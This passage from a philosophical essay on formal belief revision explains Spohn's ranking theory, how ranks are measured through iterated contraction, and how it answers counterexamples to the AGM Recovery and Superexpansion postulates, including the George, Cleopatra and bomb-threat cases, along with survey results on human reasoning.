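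The table also shows that the order of two contractions can matter. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, shows that it matters exactly when the person believes both propositions, each supports the other, and the person would not disbelieve either one on supposing the other false. The look on the teacher's face gives Lena no reason to doubt one city before the other, so a result that depends on the order is awkward. Hansson (2010), in *Multiple and iterated contraction reduced to single-step single-sentence contraction*, finds the same dependence on order in his own framework. He concludes that it prevents a person from treating two inputs equally, and that it is often better to give up several beliefs at once than in succession. If Lena followed that advice, she would keep the belief that at least one of the cities is a capital.

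### When one belief supports another

Comparing r with a + b tests whether Lena's belief about Accra is relevant to her belief about Bangui. AGM has trouble with this question, as Spohn's example of a job candidate shows. You don't know whether a candidate speaks French (F), but because of her other qualities you believe that she will get the job (J). Speaking French would be another qualification, so F is a further reason to expect J.

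In *Ranking Functions, AGM Style*, Spohn considers the most natural definition of independence available to AGM. J is independent of F if revising by F and revising by not-F leave you with the same attitude to J, whether that is belief, disbelief or neither. You believe J and have no opinion on F, so neither piece of news contradicts your beliefs, and by Preservation you still believe J in both cases. The definition therefore makes J independent of F. The same reasoning applies to every belief you have and every question on which you have no opinion, so nothing you are undecided about would be a reason for or against anything you believe.

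Ranks can represent the extra reason. The following ones fit the example.

| | She gets the job | She does not get the job |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks French | 0 | 3 |
| Does not speak French | 0 | 1 |

You believe to degree 1 that she will get the job. On the supposition that she speaks French, you believe it to degree 3, and on the supposition that she doesn't, to degree 1. In ranking theory, A supports B, or is a reason for B, when

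τ(B|A) > τ(B|not-A)

A counts against B when the left side is smaller, and the two are independent when both sides are equal. The two-sided conditional rank τ(B|A) is the rank of "A without B" minus the rank of "A and B", and τ(B|not-A) is the rank of "neither" minus the rank of "B without A". After rearranging, A supports B exactly when

κ(A and B) + κ(neither) < κ(A without B) + κ(B without A)

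For the candidate, 0 + 1 is less than 3 + 0, so F supports J. For Lena, the left side is 0 + r and the right side is a + b.

The inequality stays the same if we swap A and B, so support is always mutual. If the candidate's speaking French is a reason to expect her to get the job, then her getting the job is a reason to think she speaks French. But A can support B, and B can support C, without A supporting C. A playing card's being a heart supports its being red, and its being red supports its being a diamond, but a heart can't be a diamond.

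An AGM theorist could repair the definition for the candidate without using numbers, because you find it less plausible that the candidate speaks French and is turned down than that she doesn't speak French and is turned down. Since you have no opinion on F, an ordering of the worlds is enough for this comparison. It is not enough when the person already believes or disbelieves the proposition that is supposed to be the reason. The ranks 0, 1, 1, 3; 0, 1, 1, 2; and 0, 2, 2, 3 all put Lena's worlds in the same order, but A counts against B in the first state, is independent of B in the second, and supports B in the third. So no definition that uses only the order of the worlds can agree with the ranking definition in all three.

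Spohn thinks this failure has consequences outside the theory of belief change. Debates about knowledge and justification need an account of what makes one thing a reason for another. Bayesian networks, diagrams that artificial intelligence researchers use to reason about many uncertain variables, depend entirely on a workable notion of independence. They work with ranks in place of probabilities, but Spohn sees no way to build them on AGM.

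Repeated contraction can also show whether a person treats two propositions, A and B, as dependent, without asking about degrees of belief. Suppose the person does not disbelieve "A and B" and gives up A and then B, skipping either step if they don't hold that belief. We can then tell whether they treat the two as dependent from what they still believe about the combination of A and B.

| Belief left after giving up A, then B | Relation |
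|---|---|
| "If A, then B", or "if B, then A", or both | A supports B |
| "A or B" | A counts against B |
| None of these | A and B are independent |

You have no belief about whether the candidate speaks French, so you only have to give up the belief that she will get the job. This lowers the ranks of both worlds in the right-hand column by 1, to 2 and 0. You still believe that if she speaks French, she gets the job, so the test gives the right answer.

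### From contractions to numbers

In 1999 Spohn proposed using this test to measure ranks, an idea Matthias Hild had already had in an unpublished 1997 paper. Hild and Spohn's *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2008) works it out fully and shows how to reconstruct a person's ranking function from only the beliefs the person would have after various sequences of contractions.

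As Sophia's case showed, when a person gives up a conjunction, we can tell from what they lose which part they believe less firmly. Single contractions therefore determine how all their beliefs are ordered by firmness.

Contracting by two propositions in turn shows whether one supports the other. To test whether it does so given some condition, you make the same contractions using only the worlds where the condition holds. For instance, you can test whether speaking French is a reason to expect the job, given that the firm has an office in Lyon.

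Any four mutually exclusive propositions a, b, c and d can be arranged in two rows, with a and b above c and d. The row and the column are independent when κ(a) + κ(d) = κ(b) + κ(c), or equivalently when κ(a) − κ(b) = κ(c) − κ(d). A test of whether the row is relevant to the column therefore also compares the difference in rank between a and b with the difference between c and d.

In Sophia's beliefs about the weather, the worlds s1 to s5 had the ranks 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their order alone did not determine whether s5 was at 5 or at 4, but comparing the distance from s4 to s5 with the distance from s2 to s3 would settle it.

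| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | s5 | s4 |
| Row 2 | s3 | s2 |

Sophia stops ruling out each row in turn, and then each column. At each step she lowers the ranks of the two worlds in that row or column by the same amount until one of them reaches 0.

| She stops ruling out | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5, if it started at 5 | s5, if it started at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
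| Row 1: s4 or s5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2: s2 or s3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Column 1: s3 or s5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Column 2: s2 or s4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If s5 started at rank 5, Sophia still disbelieves it at the end, because the distance from s4 to s5 was greater than the distance from s2 to s3. If s5 started at rank 4, the two distances were equal and she no longer disbelieves any of the five worlds. The earlier way of separating these two states required her to accept a forecast to degree 1 or 2, but this one doesn't require anyone to specify how strong anything is.

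The remaining step uses a general theory of measurement from the 1971 book *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. If comparisons of distances meet certain conditions, numbers exist that represent them. For example, the comparisons must be transitive, and if each of two adjoining distances is no larger than its counterpart, their sum must be no larger than the sum of the counterparts. For ranks, the numbers are unique except that one may multiply them all by the same positive constant, as with length or weight.

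### How many propositions the measurement needs

The test for differences compares propositions that exclude one another, so it can't compare the distance from s3 to s4 with the distance from s4 to s5, since s4 occurs in both. Spohn therefore assumes that for every proposition with a finite rank there are several others, mutually exclusive, with the same rank. The final theorem requires six. This assumption can easily be met by adding an unrelated detail to the worlds. Suppose Sophia's worlds also specify which number came up when a stranger rolled a die last night. She has no opinion about the die and sees no connection with the weather, so each of her worlds splits into six of equal rank. She can then use one copy of s4 for the distance below it and another for the distance above it.

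Copies alone are not sufficient, as Lena's four worlds show. When c2 and c3 have rank 1, contractions can show that the rank of c4 is greater than 2, but never whether it is 3 or 100. A contraction that lowers c4 without bringing it to 0 lowers it by the rank of a more plausible world, c2 or c3, and brings that world to 0. Since c2 and c3 each have rank 1, such contractions can lower c4 by at most 2 in total. Spohn noted in 1999 that for any ranking function with just three ranks 0, x and y, contractions can show only whether y is less than, equal to or greater than 2x.

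Other beliefs can supply the missing standard of comparison. Suppose Lena also believes three unrelated things to degree 1 each, such as that her bus will be on time, that the library is open and that it will rain. Being wrong about all three then has rank 3. If she finds this exactly as implausible as "neither city is a capital", then c4 has rank 3 too. She can check by further contractions that the three extra beliefs are equally firm and independent.

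The theorem needs an assumption of this kind, which Spohn calls fullness. Whenever one distance is no larger than another, some proposition must mark off the smaller distance inside the larger one, measured from either end. This is true, for example, if every whole number up to the highest finite rank is the rank of some proposition. A last assumption, named after Archimedes, excludes distances too large to cover in a finite number of equal smaller steps.

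Of these conditions, only the Archimedean one follows from ranking theory itself. Richness and fullness are assumptions about how many different things a person has opinions on. On Spohn's view, someone whose opinions are too sparse still has a ranking function, but many other ranking functions would explain their changes of belief just as well.

### The laws of repeated contraction

Hild and Spohn also wanted to state, without mentioning ranks, the laws a person must follow in giving up beliefs for the measurement to work. Spohn's 2007 paper lists six.

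| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Single contraction | Each contraction satisfies the AGM contraction postulates. |
| Strong vacuity | Giving up something the person doesn't believe changes nothing, including how they would respond to later contractions. |
| Restricted commutativity | If a person disbelieves two propositions that cannot both be true, they may stop disbelieving them in either order, with the same result. |
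| Path independence | If a person must stop disbelieving two such propositions, they may do so one after the other. Or they may first stop disbelieving "one or the other" and then, if they still disbelieve one of them, stop disbelieving that. Both ways end in the same state. |
| Order preservation | When a person gives up C, propositions that entail C keep their order of plausibility among themselves, and a proposition that entails not-C keeps any lead it had over another. |
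| Iterability | All these laws continue to hold after any number of contractions. |

Anyone who gives up beliefs as ranking theory prescribes obeys these laws. Conversely, if the assumptions about richness, fullness and Archimedean distances hold, anyone who obeys the laws behaves as if they had a ranking function, which is unique up to the choice of unit.

Order preservation is the counterpart for contraction of the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for revision, so theorists who accept those postulates have little reason to object to it. Spohn regards restricted commutativity and path independence as the new contributions. The order of Lena's contractions sometimes matters, but this is no counterexample to restricted commutativity, which applies only when the two propositions she stops ruling out exclude each other. When she gives up A and then B, she stops ruling out "Accra is not a capital" and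 "Bangui is not a capital", which are both true in c4. If she instead stops ruling out "only Accra is a capital" and "only Bangui is a capital", the order makes no difference to the result.

Path independence also seems plausible in her case. Suppose she stops ruling out "only Accra" and then "only Bangui". She could instead stop ruling out "exactly one of them is a capital" and then, if she still ruled out "only Bangui", stop ruling that out too. It would be strange if her later beliefs depended on which of these she did.

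Spohn explained in 2007 that fifteen years of discussion had not produced an agreed set of laws for repeated contraction because nobody had a model to guide the search. The ranking laws have not settled the matter for theorists who prefer orderings. *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (2025) calls the basic postulates for repeated contraction largely uncontroversial, but lists three rival rules (moderate, priority and restrained contraction) that result from adding different postulates to the basic ones.

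### Why repeated revision does not serve

Revision is the more familiar change, but an observer could not use it to measure Sophia's ranks without already knowing some ranks. As her sunny Tuesday showed, a second revision also depends on how firmly she accepted the first piece of news, and that degree of acceptance is itself a rank.

Spohn rejects stipulating that she accepts every piece of news to degree 1, because this brings an arbitrary number into the procedure from the start. The degree 1 would mean nothing until somebody had fixed the unit, and a report accepted to degree 1 may be weak or strong depending on how far apart her ranks are. Contraction requires no such arbitrary choice. To give up A is to end with τ(A) = 0, and there is only one way to reach that value by shifting the A-worlds and the not-A-worlds as blocks.

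Repeated contractions don't determine repeated revisions either. Under the Levi identity, a revision ends by adding the new proposition, and that step requires a degree of belief. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) reports a similar gap in theories that use only orderings. It extends the Harper identity to repeated changes, and on that extension natural and restrained revision lead to the same kind of contraction. Knowing all of a person's contractions would therefore not be enough to tell which of the two rules the person used for revising.

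This argument assumes that giving up a belief means suspending judgment completely. If Nora's threshold for belief is above 0, she can stop believing that Paul is guilty by lowering her degree of belief to any value up to the threshold, so contraction becomes as indeterminate as revision. An observer who sees only what she believes in the strict sense can't always tell which value she ended at.

### What remains of the charge that ranks are arbitrary

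Critics have often said that nobody knows what the numbers mean. Fermé and Rott (2004), in *Revision by comparison*, grant that numbers make a theory more expressive, but say the precise significance of ranks remains largely unexplained. A probability, by contrast, has a familiar interpretation as the odds at which a person would bet, though they add that even this is open to dispute because people differ in their attitudes to risk.

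Spohn first replies that the demand is misplaced. He suspects that it rests on operationalism, the doctrine that a theoretical concept has meaning only if one can define it by observations, in this case of what a person believes before and after a change. Most philosophers of science gave up that doctrine decades ago. Spohn doubts that this reply would convince his critics, so he also meets the demand by measuring ranks through contraction. He compares the result with the history of utility. Economists accepted numerical utilities only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences that satisfy certain axioms determine them. Beliefs that satisfy the laws of repeated contraction determine ranks in a similar way.

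This refutes the complaint that ranking functions with different numbers but the same ordering differ only in vague feelings. Whether Lena's last rank is 2 or 3 determines whether she still believes, after giving up both beliefs, that at least one of the two cities is a capital. The reply also improves on Huber's measurement by witnesses, which requires independent sources of equal reliability.

One remaining difficulty is that the measurement requires an observer to know exactly what a person has given up. Spohn defends Intersection by noting that an angry look could cause a revision, a contraction by the whole answer, a contraction by both parts at once or two contractions in a row. This ambiguity also makes it hard to collect the data for measuring ranks. One could ask Lena directly what she would still believe if she came to doubt A and then B. But she would have to imagine doubts with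 no content beyond the doubts themselves, and four such steps, as in Sophia's test, would be hard for anyone. Spohn concedes that people have no reliable intuitions about differences between degrees of disbelief, so he derives these differences from contractions. But it is doubtful that people have reliable intuitions about four contractions in a row either.

The AGM postulates raise a milder version of this difficulty. They also cover changes that a person never makes, since only one of the many possible pieces of news arrives. But each of these hypothetical changes starts from the person's present state, whereas measuring ranks also requires changes that start from states the person has never been in.

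The second difficulty is that the measurement presupposes the laws. Suppose Lena uses natural contraction, the counterpart of natural revision. To give up A, she adds the most plausible not-A-worlds to her core and keeps the other worlds in their old order. If she starts with c1 first, c2 and c3 level and c4 last, giving up A adds c3, and giving up B then adds c2. She never adds c4, so she always ends up believing that at least one of the cities is a capital, and her behaviour reveals nothing about the distances between worlds beyond their order.

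Hild and Spohn's theorem can't show that she is wrong to behave like this, because it applies only to people who obey the laws. The best argument against her is the case with ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2. If her only reasons for thinking that at least one city is a capital were her separate beliefs about Accra and Bangui, she has no reason left to think so after giving up both. An opponent of ranks has to either express this with orderings alone or deny it.

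Measurement was never meant to solve the third difficulty. It establishes what Lena's ranks are, given her dispositions to give up beliefs, but not what they should be. Whether her last rank should be 2 or 3 depends on whether she has a reason to think that at least one of the cities is a capital, apart from her separate beliefs about each. The strength of such a reason, like that of a witness's report, depends on other ranks she has.

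## George the criminal and the bomb threat: objections that strike both theories

Hansson offered his story about the two African capitals as a counterexample to an AGM postulate, but Spohn had to answer it too. Ranking revision and contraction satisfy all sixteen postulates, so any sound counterexample to one of them also counts against ranking theory. Spohn accepts this in his chapter in Hansson's volume, where he describes his defence of AGM as a defence of his own theory.

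Ranking theorists can answer objections to Success by giving evidence a strength, and objections to Preservation by raising the threshold for belief. Raising the threshold does not answer objections to Recovery or Superexpansion, because both postulates hold at every threshold.

### George and the district attorney

Under Recovery, a person who gives up a belief and then accepts it again regains everything they lost by giving it up. This is often plainly right. Fermé, Garapa and colleagues (2024), in *Relevance, recovery and recuperation*, repeat the example of a man who feels for his latchkey in his usual pocket, doesn't find it and stops believing he has it with him. Half a second later he finds the key and regains the belief.

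Hansson's 1999 textbook has a case where Recovery seems plainly wrong. Someone we'll call Ida believes that George is a murderer, and therefore a criminal. Then she hears the district attorney say that there is no evidence that George is a criminal. She stops believing that he is a criminal, and so also that he is a murderer, but she doesn't conclude that he is innocent. Next she learns that the police have arrested him, perhaps for something minor, and accepts that he is a criminal after all. Recovery then requires her to believe again that he is a murderer.

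Spohn gives "murderer" rank 0, "some other criminal" rank 1 and "no criminal" rank 2. The table shows the change Hansson describes and the one Spohn thinks people really make. In both, Ida accepts the news of the arrest to degree 1.

| Ida's changes | Murderer | Other criminal | No criminal | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | George is a murderer |
| Hansson: gives up "criminal" | 0 | 1 | 0 | He is a murderer or no criminal at all |
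| Then accepts "criminal" | 0 | 1 | 1 | He is a murderer |
| Spohn: from the start, gives up "murderer" | 0 | 0 | 1 | He is a criminal of some kind |
| Then gives up "criminal" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing about George |
| Then accepts "criminal" | 0 | 0 | 1 | He is a criminal of some kind |

In Hansson's description, the district attorney's remark leaves Ida believing that George can't be an ordinary thief, so when he is arrested she concludes that he is a murderer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a harsher version, in which she learns that he is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, Recovery requires her to conclude that he is a mass murderer.

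Spohn thinks that hearers silently add "let alone a murderer" to the remark, so they give up the stronger claim first and then the weaker one. The three possibilities are steps on a scale, where normally one value is most plausible and the others are less plausible the farther they are from it. The ranks 0, 1, 2 fit this pattern, but 0, 1, 0 don't, because both ends are more plausible than the middle.

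The order of the two steps matters. If Ida gives up "criminal" first, she no longer believes "murderer" either, so the second step changes nothing and she stays at 0, 1, 0. She can avoid the question of order by giving up both beliefs at once under Spohn's rule for multiple contraction, which leaves her with no opinion about George.

Recovery is sometimes right even about George. Suppose the police are investigating a single murder, and the only question is whether George committed it. Then "some other criminal" might have rank 9, while "no criminal" still has rank 2. If Ida gives up "murderer", the ranks of "murderer", "some other criminal" and "no criminal" become 0, 7 and 0, so she no longer believes "criminal" either. When she hears of the arrest, she concludes that he is the murderer after all. This is the reasonable result, and it comes from the same procedure that avoided the absurd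 one in Hansson's story.

Spohn's explanation fits the case, but accepting it means accepting that, for beliefs about a scale, the contraction that obeys Recovery is often one that nobody should perform on its own. Suppose somebody expects a train at five, finds a quarter past less plausible and half past less plausible still. If they stop believing that it will come before half past, AGM contraction leaves them thinking that it may come at five or at half past, but not at a quarter past. Nobody thinks like this, and the same problem can arise with beliefs about prices, dates, distances and many other scales.

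### Beliefs that rest on a single reason

David Makinson diagnosed the problem differently in a 1997 article that Spohn discusses. Ida, he observes, believes George is a criminal only because she believes he is a murderer. Her belief that he is a murderer if he is a criminal rests on that same belief alone, so she should give it up too. Makinson concludes that Recovery fails once a theory includes the reasons for beliefs, but that it has no intuitive counterexamples when the theory is "naked", meaning a bare set of statements closed under logical consequence.

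Spohn draws the opposite lesson, that bare sets of statements poorly represent the beliefs of someone who gives one up. He can't use Makinson's defence anyway, because a ranking function contains reasons and still satisfies Recovery. He also doubts that people often believe something for only one reason.

But ranks can express Makinson's point. With the ranks 0, 1, 2, "murderer" is not Ida's only ground for "criminal", since on the supposition that George is no murderer she still believes to degree 2 − 1 = 1 that he is a criminal. If "murderer" is her only ground, the two possibilities in which he is no murderer must be equally plausible, say with ranks 0, 1, 1. Giving up "murderer" then takes her to 0, 0, 0 in one step, so she loses "criminal" as well, and the arrest doesn't bring "murderer" back. If she instead gives up "criminal" from the same state, she arrives at 0, 1, 0, and the arrest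 does bring "murderer" back. So we don't need a new kind of contraction to account for Ida's reasons. Because she has no other ground for believing that George is a criminal, the district attorney's remark probably undermines her belief that he is a murderer.

In the encyclopedia's other example, somebody reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. They learn that the book is a historical novel, so they give up the belief that she had a child. A reliable source then tells them that she did have one. By Recovery, they again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although their only source for either is the novel.

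Suppose the reader's ranks are 0 for both children, 1 for only a son, 1 for only a daughter and 2 for neither. Giving up "Cleopatra had a child" lowers the rank of "neither" to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so when the reliable source says she had a child, the reader again believes she had both a son and a daughter. But the reader has learned that the book is worthless as evidence, and Shenoy's rule allows its reports to be subtracted. If the book contributed strength 1 each for the son and the daughter, subtracting both reports leaves all four worlds at rank 0. The reliable source then raises only the rank of "neither", and the reader believes Cleopatra had a child without knowing whether it was a son or a daughter.

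Subtracting a report breaks no postulate, because it is not a contraction. AGM has no counterpart to it, since neither a belief set nor an entrenchment ordering records how much a source contributed. Ranking theory therefore has a better reply to this example than AGM does, provided that the person who read the book remembers what came from it.

Isaac Levi objects to Recovery with an example. You believe that someone tossed a coin and that it landed heads. Then you come to doubt that anyone tossed it, and give up both beliefs. Once you believe again that someone tossed it, Recovery makes you also believe again that it landed heads. Levi thinks it obvious that you should have no opinion on how it landed.

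Spohn agrees about the normal case but explains it by presupposition. A coin can't have landed heads in a toss unless there was a toss, and he suggests that people who withdraw a presupposition also withdraw, as a separate step, whatever depends on it. "Jim quit smoking" splits into "Jim used to smoke" and "Jim doesn't smoke now". Someone who doubts only that Jim used to smoke keeps the second part, so when the doubt passes they rightly believe again that he quit. "John won the race" doesn't split this way, because if there was no race, it is unclear what John is supposed to have done. The belief that the coin landed heads doesn't split either. An exception would be a case where everybody saw heads but the validity of the toss was disputed. Recovery gives the right answer there once the referee allows the toss.

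George's case, which involves a scale, then needs a different explanation from the coin's, which does not. Subtraction seems to explain both. Whatever makes you doubt the toss normally discredits the observation or report from which you learned that the coin landed heads, just as the district attorney's remark discredits Ida's evidence for the murder. In the referee's case the observation stands, so there is nothing to subtract from your belief that the coin landed heads.

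### Contraction without Recovery

Other theorists have tried to change the definition of contraction, which leaves AGM's account of revision untouched. Under the Levi identity, a revision ends by adding the new proposition, and this step removes any extra worlds that a contraction let in by giving up more beliefs. Makinson showed that among all the ways of giving up beliefs that lead to the same revisions, exactly one satisfies the AGM postulates for contraction. Someone convinced by George's case can therefore reject Recovery and keep all eight revision postulates.

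The best-known replacement is mild contraction, which Levi (2004) defends in *Mild Contraction*. Rott and Pagnucco (1997) call it severe withdrawal in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*. To give up A, a person finds the smallest sphere that contains a not-A-world and takes the whole sphere as their new core. In terms of ranks, the new core consists of every world whose rank is at most κ(not-A).

Rott and Pagnucco argue that AGM treats plausibility inconsistently. When Ida gives up "criminal" under AGM, she admits the possibility that George is not a criminal, at rank 2, but excludes the possibility that he is some other kind of criminal, at rank 1, although she finds the second more plausible. In their view, a person who admits one world should admit every world they find at least as plausible. Ida then admits all three possibilities, and she concludes from the arrest only that George is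 a criminal of some kind. Their approach also gives the right result in the train example. Spohn accepts these descriptions of the examples and rejects only the view that they call for a different basic operation.

AGM's founders wanted people to give up as little as possible, but mild contraction removes much more than necessary. Giving up a belief of degree d removes every belief of degree d or less, however unrelated. The encyclopedia's example is a scholar who believes to degree 2 that her car is in front of the house and to degree 5 that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She can't give up the second belief without also giving up the first. Of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one can't be given up without the other. Rott and Pagnucco themselves recognized that this is implausible.

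Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz therefore suggested that a reasonable contraction should lie between AGM's and severe withdrawal. Fermé and colleagues develop such a contraction, ring withdrawal, from an idea of Abhaya Nayak's. A person who gives up A also treats as possible every world exactly as plausible as the most plausible worlds where A is false. The scholar can doubt Shakespeare's authorship and keep her belief about the car, because a world where only the car is missing has rank 2 and she adds only worlds of rank 5. If she held both beliefs to degree 5, she would still lose both.

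Ring withdrawal doesn't help Ida, though. With the ranks 0, 1, 2, the only possibility at rank 2 is that George is no criminal, so she arrives at the same core as under AGM, and after the arrest she again believes that he is a murderer. Ring withdrawal helps only if she finds "other criminal" and "no criminal" equally plausible. The original belief about Cleopatra's children returns as well, since "neither" is alone at its rank.

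In an earlier proposal, Levi let a person choose among more candidates than the largest surviving parts of a belief set. *Levi Contractions and AGM Contractions* (Hansson and Olsson 1995) proved that if the choice follows a suitable measure of informational value, the resulting contraction satisfies Intersection and Conjunctive inclusion without Recovery, so orderly behaviour with conjunctions does not require Recovery. Still, the encyclopedia's July 2026 revision lists finding a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

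Hansson's belief bases avoid the problem by distinguishing the beliefs that a person holds independently, which the base lists, from those that only follow from them. Suppose Ida's base contains "George is a murderer" and nothing else about him. To give up "criminal", she must delete this entry. The belief that he is a murderer if he is a criminal was only derived from it, so that belief disappears too, and the arrest later adds only "George is a criminal". Levi's coin works in the same way. If Ida also has an independent reason to think that George is either the murderer or innocent, that belief is in the base and survives, and the arrest rightly leads her back to "murderer".

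These are the right answers in both versions of the story, and they need neither a scale nor a presupposition. But the theory depends on how a person's beliefs are divided into entries. Somebody whose base has the two entries "Accra is a capital" and "Bangui is a capital" can give up the first and keep the second. Somebody whose base has the single entry "Accra and Bangui are capitals" loses both, although the two people believe the same things. This may reflect a real difference, for instance if the second person learned both facts from one sentence. But a base has no degrees, so it can't represent two beliefs that partly depend on the same source, as the ranks 0, 2, 2, 3 did for Lena.

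### The bomb threat

Superexpansion is the revision counterpart of the postulate that Hansson attacked with the example of the two capitals. Given the basic postulates, it amounts to the principle that a person who would believe X on learning A, and would also believe X on learning B, would believe X on learning "A or B". Ranking revision satisfies it because every lowest-ranked world where "A or B" is true is also a lowest-ranked A-world or a lowest-ranked B-world.

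The philosopher Arthur Paul Pedersen sent Spohn a counterexample to it. A president believes that neither his northern nor his southern neighbour will bomb his country. His chief intelligence officer is competent, serious and honest.

- If the officer tells him that the northern neighbour will bomb, he believes it and still believes that the southern one won't. So he believes that they won't both do it.
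- If the officer names the southern neighbour instead, he again believes that they won't both do it.
- If the officer says that the northern neighbour or the southern neighbour or both will bomb, he takes the possibility of a double attack seriously. He no longer believes that they won't both do it.

Spohn's ranks for the president are 2 for a double attack, 1 for an attack by either neighbour alone and 0 for none. The president accepts each report to degree 1.

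| World | Before | "North" | "South" | "North or South or both" | Then stops ruling out a double attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only North attacks | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only South attacks | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither attacks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of belief that they won't both attack | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the president revises by the third report alone, he believes to degree 1 that there won't be a double attack, as Superexpansion requires. To reach Pedersen's result, he must also give up that belief, which is the change in the last column.

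Spohn argues that the officer's words call for both a revision and a contraction. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers say as much as they have grounds for. An officer who says "North or South or both" therefore conveys that he can't name the attacker and that he doesn't exclude a double attack. A president who trusts him adopts the officer's doubts along with his belief, so the president revises by what the officer said and contracts by "they won't both attack".

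A variation supports this reading. Suppose the officer says, "The northern neighbour will bomb, or both will." This is logically equivalent to "The northern neighbour will bomb", so by Congruence the president should respond to the two sentences in the same way. But nobody would choose the longer sentence unless they took a double attack seriously, so a president who hears it should stop assuming that the south will stay out. The difference in how the president should respond must come from the choice of words.

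Ranks can also give Pedersen's result in a single revision, if the worlds specify what the officer says. Suppose the president would not be surprised to hear the officer add "or both" if a double attack were coming, but would be surprised to degree 1 if only one neighbour were about to attack, and to degree 4 if neither were. Adding these numbers to the original ranks gives 2 for each single attack and for the double attack, and 4 for "neither". After we subtract 2, the ranks are 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the president no longer rules out a double attack. This does not violate Superexpansion, because he has revised by "the officer said these words", which is a different proposition from "at least one neighbour will attack".

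We can test Spohn's explanation by removing the speaker. Suppose the president learns the same thing from a siren that sounds whenever at least one of the two air forces takes off. If he thinks the neighbours act independently, one attack is enough to explain the siren, and it seems he should still not expect two. If he thinks they may be acting together, a double attack might have rank 1, like each single one. The siren then leaves him undecided about a double attack, but so would news that the northern planes had taken off. He would violate Superexpansion only if news of an attack by either neighbour would lead him to expect the other to stay out, yet the siren would leave him with no opinion on a double attack. That combination looks like a mistake, so the case against Superexpansion seems to depend on the officer's phrasing.

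### Do these replies make the postulates untestable?

The crudest defence of the postulates dismisses the examples altogether. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, says that AGM describes rational revision, so real cases that break its postulates are irrational. This can't settle the dispute, because the critics argue that Ida and the president seem perfectly rational.

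Spohn is more cautious but reaches a similar conclusion. He holds that the meaning of what people say interacts with changes of belief in many ways that nobody has studied systematically, so an intuition about an example always has several possible explanations. He concludes that no example can directly refute a basic axiom, and that the axioms must be justified on theoretical grounds, such as the measurement of ranks by repeated contraction. He explains nearly every example differently, and says he does so on purpose.

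A critic may reasonably suspect that this method could rescue any postulate. The two sides can agree about an example and still disagree about what follows from it. Pacuit and colleagues quote Stalnaker on a well-known counterexample by Hans Rott, which depends on what a message reveals about its source. Rott concludes that the example conflicts with the postulates, while Stalnaker concludes that it doesn't meet the conditions for applying them.

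Pacuit and colleagues propose a way to tell genuine counterexamples from misapplications of the theory. They use a condition from Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern's work on when a person can accept a message's content and ignore how the message came about. The condition, called coarsening at random, is roughly that the message must be equally likely in every world where it is true. If an example fails this condition, its set of worlds is too coarse, and the remedy is to add the missing detail. The example is a genuine counterexample only if no such refinement is possible or every refinement is contrived.

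By this standard the bomb threat is a misapplication. The president finds "or both" less surprising in some worlds where the report is true than in others, and the refinement that records the officer's words is natural. It also predicts that equivalent sentences will have different effects when a speaker chooses between them, and that this difference will disappear when a siren gives the warning instead. Because these predictions can be checked, the defence doesn't make Superexpansion untestable.

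Recovery fares worse. The natural refinement of George's case adds a proposition about the evidence, for instance that the evidence against him is worthless, and Ida then revises by this proposition instead of contracting by "criminal". But the same refinement works for Cleopatra, the coin and almost any everyday example, since people who stop believing something have usually learned something that made them stop. If we redescribe all these cases as revisions, Recovery applies to hardly any of them. It still holds for a well-defined operation, setting the ranks of A and not-A equal, which Hild and Spohn need to measure ranks. As advice to Ida about what to believe after hearing the district attorney, it is at best incomplete, because it doesn't tell her which beliefs to give up.

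### What people do in experiments

Experiments can't refute a theory of ideal reasoners, but they bear on whether its postulates are as intuitive as their defenders suggest. Baker, Denny and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning*, turned the eight revision postulates into survey questions. Some were short stories, for example about wildlife or a bag of stationery, and others used letters in place of sentences. They recruited 40 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 30 responses after checks on attention and English. The table shows how often the answers matched what the postulates require.

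| Postulate | Stories | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | 100% | 53% |
| Success | 90% | 77% |
| Subexpansion | 77% | 40% |
| Preservation | 50% | 57% |
| Consistency | 50% | 37% |
| Superexpansion | 38% | 37% |
| Congruence | 27% | 40% |
| Inclusion | 23% | 60% |

Baker and colleagues counted a postulate as matching human reasoning if it reached 50% in both forms, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Only Closure, Success and Preservation met it. The low figure for Congruence fits Spohn's view that people draw different conclusions from logically equivalent sentences, but it could also mean that the respondents didn't see that the sentences were equivalent.

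Superexpansion did badly in both forms, which seems to support Pedersen. But in a separate survey with 29 usable responses, the same team tested the principle that Pedersen's president violates, as a rule from the logic of everyday inference: if a conclusion plausibly follows from each of two statements, it plausibly follows from "one or the other". It got 76% in a story and 59% with letters, and was the only one of the five rules they tested from that logic to pass. The two results can't both measure people's attitude to one principle. With about 30 people in each group and different questions, the wording probably made much of the difference.

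A later study, Baker's *An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning* (2022), suggests the same. In its follow-up surveys, people judged the plausibility of a postulate's premises and of its conclusion separately, instead of deciding whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Their judgments then tended to agree with the postulates. This test is easier to pass, since someone may find both parts plausible without seeing any connection between them.

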